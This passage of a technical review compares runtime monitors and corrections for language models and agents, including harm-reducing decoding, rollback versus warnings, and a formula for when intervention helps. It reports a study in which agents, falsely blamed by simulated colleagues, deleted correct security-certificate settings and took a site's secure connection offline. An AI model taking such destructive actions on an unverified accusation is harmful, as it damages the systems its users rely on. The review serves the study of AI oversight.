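| Self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

Self-criticism had the best balance of harm reduction and quality, matching subtraction on harm and coming within a fraction of a point of reward-guided decoding on quality. Much of its effect came from the fixed opening phrase. When the program inserted only that phrase and let the model continue, harmful replies fell to 6.09%, giving about 70% of the full improvement over plain resampling.

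The same guard raised the alarms, supplied the rewards and judged the final replies, so a different judge might have found more harm. Reward-guided decoding reduced harm least of the three, although it should have gained most from this arrangement because it directly targets the guard's score. It can choose only among ten tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, so it may be unable to change the subject. The results also come from a single 7-billion-parameter model in ordinary chat.

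### The same correction, always on or after an alarm

Hu and colleagues also applied the two logit methods to every token of every reply. Each cell gives the rate of harmful replies, then quality.

| Correction | Always on | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-model subtraction | 6.55% / 0.01 | 4.57% / 49.6 |
| Reward-guided decoding | 11.59% / 53.1 | 6.59% / 56.2 |

Always-on subtraction left almost no usable text. At full strength, subtraction cancels whatever the two models agree on. If both models give a sensible word a logit of 10 and a nonsensical one a logit of −5, the two words end up at 0 and become equally likely. DExperts avoids this by adding only the difference between two auxiliary models' logits to the base model's logits.

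The on-demand version uses the same arithmetic, so the text it writes may be no better, but it writes much less of it. An average wait of 57.7 tokens means about 0.44 refills per reply, so more than half of the replies probably contained no corrected text, and their quality raises the average.

For subtraction, timing changed quality by 50 points, while the three on-demand corrections differed from each other by less than 7, so timing mattered more than the choice between the best channels. Timing had a smaller effect on reward-guided decoding, which gained 3 points of quality and produced 5 points less harm when used only after an alarm.

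The on-demand versions also had the advantage that the guard checked each refill and could reject it. One variant removed most of this advantage by rolling back once, after the first alarm, and applying subtraction to the rest of the reply without further checks. Harmful replies fell to 3.54% and quality was 45.4, so waiting for an alarm was enough to preserve most of the quality.

Messages to an agent show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor watches an agent for problems such as loops and unsupported claims, and retrieves matching lessons from earlier recoveries. With a fixed set of lessons, an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B earned an average reward of 0.364 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. When the agent also had all the lessons in its context from the start, its average reward fell to 0.296. On a set of recorded web tasks, completion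 fell from 65.1% to 59.9%.

Unneeded advice did more damage. In a separate WebShop test, the agent scored 0.170 without help and 0.468 with Sentry. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether help was needed, the agent scored 0.136, which was lower than its score without help.

### Undoing an action or warning the agent

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared two corrections for agents. The monitor was a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained to predict from each step whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that a step from a failing run received a higher risk score than a step from a successful run 94% of the time.

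When the predicted risk of failure passed 60%, the monitor either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning that it might lead to failure, with a request to reconsider. The warning did not identify a mistake. Agents had 15 actions per task, and the monitor could intervene up to three times.

The tests covered HotPotQA (questions that need several facts), GAIA (research tasks with web and file tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The second figure in each pair comes from a calibrated version of the monitor, whose scores were rescaled to match actual failure rates more closely.

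| Benchmark and agent | No correction | Undo the action | Append a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 / 54.7 | 51.3 / 49.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 | 67.3 / 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 / 38.5 | 34.7 / 36.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 / 12.2 | 8.9 / 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 / 27.8 | 23.3 / 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 / 16.7 | 12.2 / 14.4 |
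| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 / 6.9 | 8.6 / 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 / 15.0 | 15.3 / 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 / 15.8 | 15.3 / 16.5 |

Undoing the action did better than the warning in 13 of the 18 matched comparisons and worse in 4, but the two never differed by more than 6 points. The choice of agent mattered far more. MiniMax lost 25 to 35 points on HotPotQA and GAIA whichever correction it received, while the other two agents lost at most 11.

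Most of the gaps between the two corrections are also within the noise. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that their tests could reliably detect effects of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. In the main runs, an undone action also came with a message, so the comparison did not cleanly separate the two channels. Removing that message lowered HotPotQA scores by 1 point for Qwen and 2 for GLM.

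A more specific warning did not reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of the suspected problem, Qwen's HotPotQA score with warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without correction. MiniMax's score fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### How an accurate monitor did so much damage

Much of the harm came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. In one HotPotQA run, the agent had to name the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It identified Laurie Metcalf at once, but the monitor interrupted before it could answer. The agent then started searching, which set off more alarms, and it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which could account for most of MiniMax's losses.

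Vasudev and colleagues found that every disruption they analysed involved a run that would have succeeded within its first two steps. They recommend that monitors wait at least two steps before intervening. But on ALFWorld, where Qwen usually failed, allowing rollback only later in the run lowered its success rate from 5.8% to 4.3%.

The monitor was also less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks steps, not how many alarms it raises at a given threshold. In one pass over 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen failed 42 without correction, but the monitor used all three of its interventions on 78, so it must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that Qwen had solved alone. Calibrated rollback scored 51.0% with this monitor and 49.0% when the program intervened equally often at random. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting a high AUROC, but weaker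 evidence about monitors that seldom raise false alarms.

Before calibration, the monitor intervened about equally often with both agents (2.78 times per task for MiniMax and 2.50 for GLM), yet rollback cut MiniMax's HotPotQA score by 26 points and left GLM's unchanged. False alarms therefore do not explain the difference, and the two agents evidently responded very differently to interruption.

### When the rescues outnumber the losses

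Vasudev and colleagues derive a simple rule for whether a correction raises an agent's success rate. Let p be the share of runs that fail without correction, r the recovery rate and d the disruption rate. Correction rescues a fraction r of the failing runs and ruins a fraction d of the others, so

change in success = p · r − (1 − p) · d

This is positive when p · r is greater than d − p · d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p · (r + d) > d, so correction helps when

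p > d / (r + d)

In the HotPotQA pass above, undoing actions rescued 7 of Qwen's 42 failures (r = 0.17) and ruined 11 of its 58 successes (d = 0.19). At those rates, correction would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. Qwen failed 42% of the time, so correction left it with 4 fewer successes.

A pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks gave the opposite result. Qwen failed 89% of the time, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so correction should help. The predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 points.

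The pilot's gain of 4.7 points agrees with the rule's prediction, but the same runs supplied the rates, so the agreement doesn't test the rule. The 202-task evaluation is a better test. Undoing actions gained 2.1 points there and warnings gained 2.8, so the pilot's gain was in the right direction but too large. The pilot's reported figures fit three passes over the 50 tasks, with 9 of 16 successes ruined and 16 of 134 failures rescued. With only 16 successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and three quarters.

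These figures also show why counts of runs should be kept separate from rates. Correction rescued 16 runs and ruined 9, even though the disruption rate (d) was nearly five times the recovery rate (r). Vasudev and colleagues mix the two when they write that d/r was below 1 wherever ALFWorld results improved. When d/r is above 1, they also advise choosing between finished runs instead of intervening, which would have ruled out the correction that helped in their own pilot.

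The paper's combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are not a reliable source for r and d. The paper lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries for MiniMax, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged, but the main results show losses of at least 25 points. The counts are also inconsistent with the paper's disruption-to-recovery ratio of 7.3 to 1 for MiniMax.

Chance also affects both rates, since an agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time without help. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that always picking the better of two finished runs would raise Qwen's HotPotQA score by 11 points. If neither run was corrected, about 11 tasks in 100 switch from failure to success by luck, and about as many switch the other way. Luck alone could therefore produce the 7 rescues and 11 losses in the corrected pass.

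Luck adds equally to both counts on average, so it cancels out of the change in success, but it inflates r and d. A pilot should therefore include a second uncorrected run of each task. Luck also makes the threshold unreliable for tasks of a different difficulty, where both rates may change.

Even with a perfect monitor, these corrections would not have raised scores much. If the monitor had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, d would have been zero, and undoing actions would have raised HotPotQA scores by 4.0 to 7.7 points. A larger gain would require a correction that rescues a larger share of failures.

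### When failure does harm

The rule treats a rescued run and a ruined run as equally important. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is an unfinished task, but deleting an archive is much worse than leaving a disk full. Suppose a harmful failure is H times as bad as an unfinished task, every failure is harmful, and a ruined run merely ends unfinished. Preventing a failure is then worth H times as much as completing one more task, and correction is worthwhile when

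p > d / (H · r + d)

With the pilot's rates, the threshold falls from 82% to 32% when H is 10, and to about 4% when H is 100. When H is 100, a correction that ruined more than half of an agent's good runs would be justified even if the agent deleted the archive in only one run in twenty. For such an agent, r should count harm prevented, whether or not the agent finishes the task. A block with a low recovery rate on a task benchmark may therefore have a high one here.

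Real failures include both harmful and harmless ones, so a developer should measure both. If a correction reduces harmful outcomes from 3% to 1% of runs and completed tasks from 90% to 80%, harmless unfinished runs rise from 7% to 19%. The correction is then worthwhile if a harmful outcome is more than six times as bad as a harmless unfinished run.

This calculation changes if the correction itself can cause harm. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied how agents react when someone falsely blames their correct work for a problem. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate settings for an error, and some agents deleted the settings, which took the site's secure connection offline. Across 14 models, false accusations led agents to damage correct work in 12.5 to 60.1% of runs. The accusations came from simulated colleagues and files, so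 these rates don't measure the damage a monitor's false alarms would cause. The results still show that a mistaken warning can turn a successful run into a harmful one, and a developer would then have to multiply those disruptions by H as well.

Mao and colleagues also compared ways of limiting the damage, using two models in four agent programs. Without protection, agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule to demand new evidence before reversing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. The rate was 11.9% with a gate that withheld every destructive action until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed the action, and 10.8% with a gate that acted only after an alarm. The rule stopped more agents from accepting blame than the first gate did. Every accusation in the test was false, so the results don't show how often these protections would obstruct a needed repair.

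### Newer comparisons

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates rollback from the lesson an agent draws from its failure. A reviewer inspects the run at intervals or when the agent asks. If it finds a problem, the system can restore an earlier state of both the environment and the conversation, and can add notes on what went wrong to the system prompt. The table shows DeepSeek-V3's success rate on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

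| Recovery method | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 67.9% |
| Notes only | 70.5% |
| Rollback only | 69.4% |
| Both, with adaptive review times | 76.8% |
| Both, with a fixed review schedule | 69.0% |

Combining notes with rollback gained 8.9 points, about twice the sum of their separate gains. This makes sense because an agent rolled back without notes can repeat its mistake, and notes alone don't undo the mistake's effects. The percentages imply a test of 271 tasks, so the results for notes alone and rollback alone differ by only three tasks, too few to show clearly which is better. Changing only the review schedule lowered the score by 7.7 points, as much as removing either component.

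The gain also contrasts with the losses in *The Intervention Paradox*, where the program undid one action and gave a generic warning. Yu and colleagues' system chooses how far to roll back and explains the failure. It rolled back less than once per task on average. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, but more specific advice and fewer interruptions are both plausible reasons for the better result.

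Ji and colleagues used a cleaner design, in which they copied runs at 200 alarms. One copy in each pair received Sentry's advice, the other continued without it, and neither received further corrections. The advised copy finished with a better score in 74 pairs, a worse one in 25 and the same score in 101. Sentry classified 60.5% of the advised copies as having overcome the immediate problem, compared with 33.5% of the others, so about a third of the flagged problems would have been resolved without advice. The experiment tested only one channel, but the same design could compare several.

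Robot experiments show how much the response to an alarm can matter. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested six responses at the same alarm threshold on a model that turns images and instructions into movements. A scripted retreat raised the success rate by 17.9 points in matched runs, while a planner that took over at every alarm lowered it by about 15. The second figure shows only the direction of the effect, because the experimenters did not save the matched results. *RESCUE* (2026) adds that a better response to the same alarm can improve the outcome without making the monitor worth using.

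Keeping the monitor fixed limits what can be learned, because the best moment to raise an alarm depends on the correction that follows. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and tried continuing, handing the task to an expert system, and quitting. When the predicted failure risk was above 70%, handing over was best at 46% of points and quitting at 48%, so a risk score alone could not distinguish these cases.

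They then kept the monitor's inputs and learning method the same but trained it to predict how much a handover would achieve instead of whether the agent would fail. The average loss compared with the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success earns about 1. In a live test with GPT-5.4 taking over, a controller trained on the results of each choice handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, compared with 48% and 37% for one that relied on predicted failure.

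An alarm tuned for one channel may therefore put another at a disadvantage. In the disk example, a block works best when the monitor waits for the delete command, while a reminder has to arrive before the agent issues it. A developer choosing between them should first compare both with the same alarm, then tune the alarm for each and compare them again.
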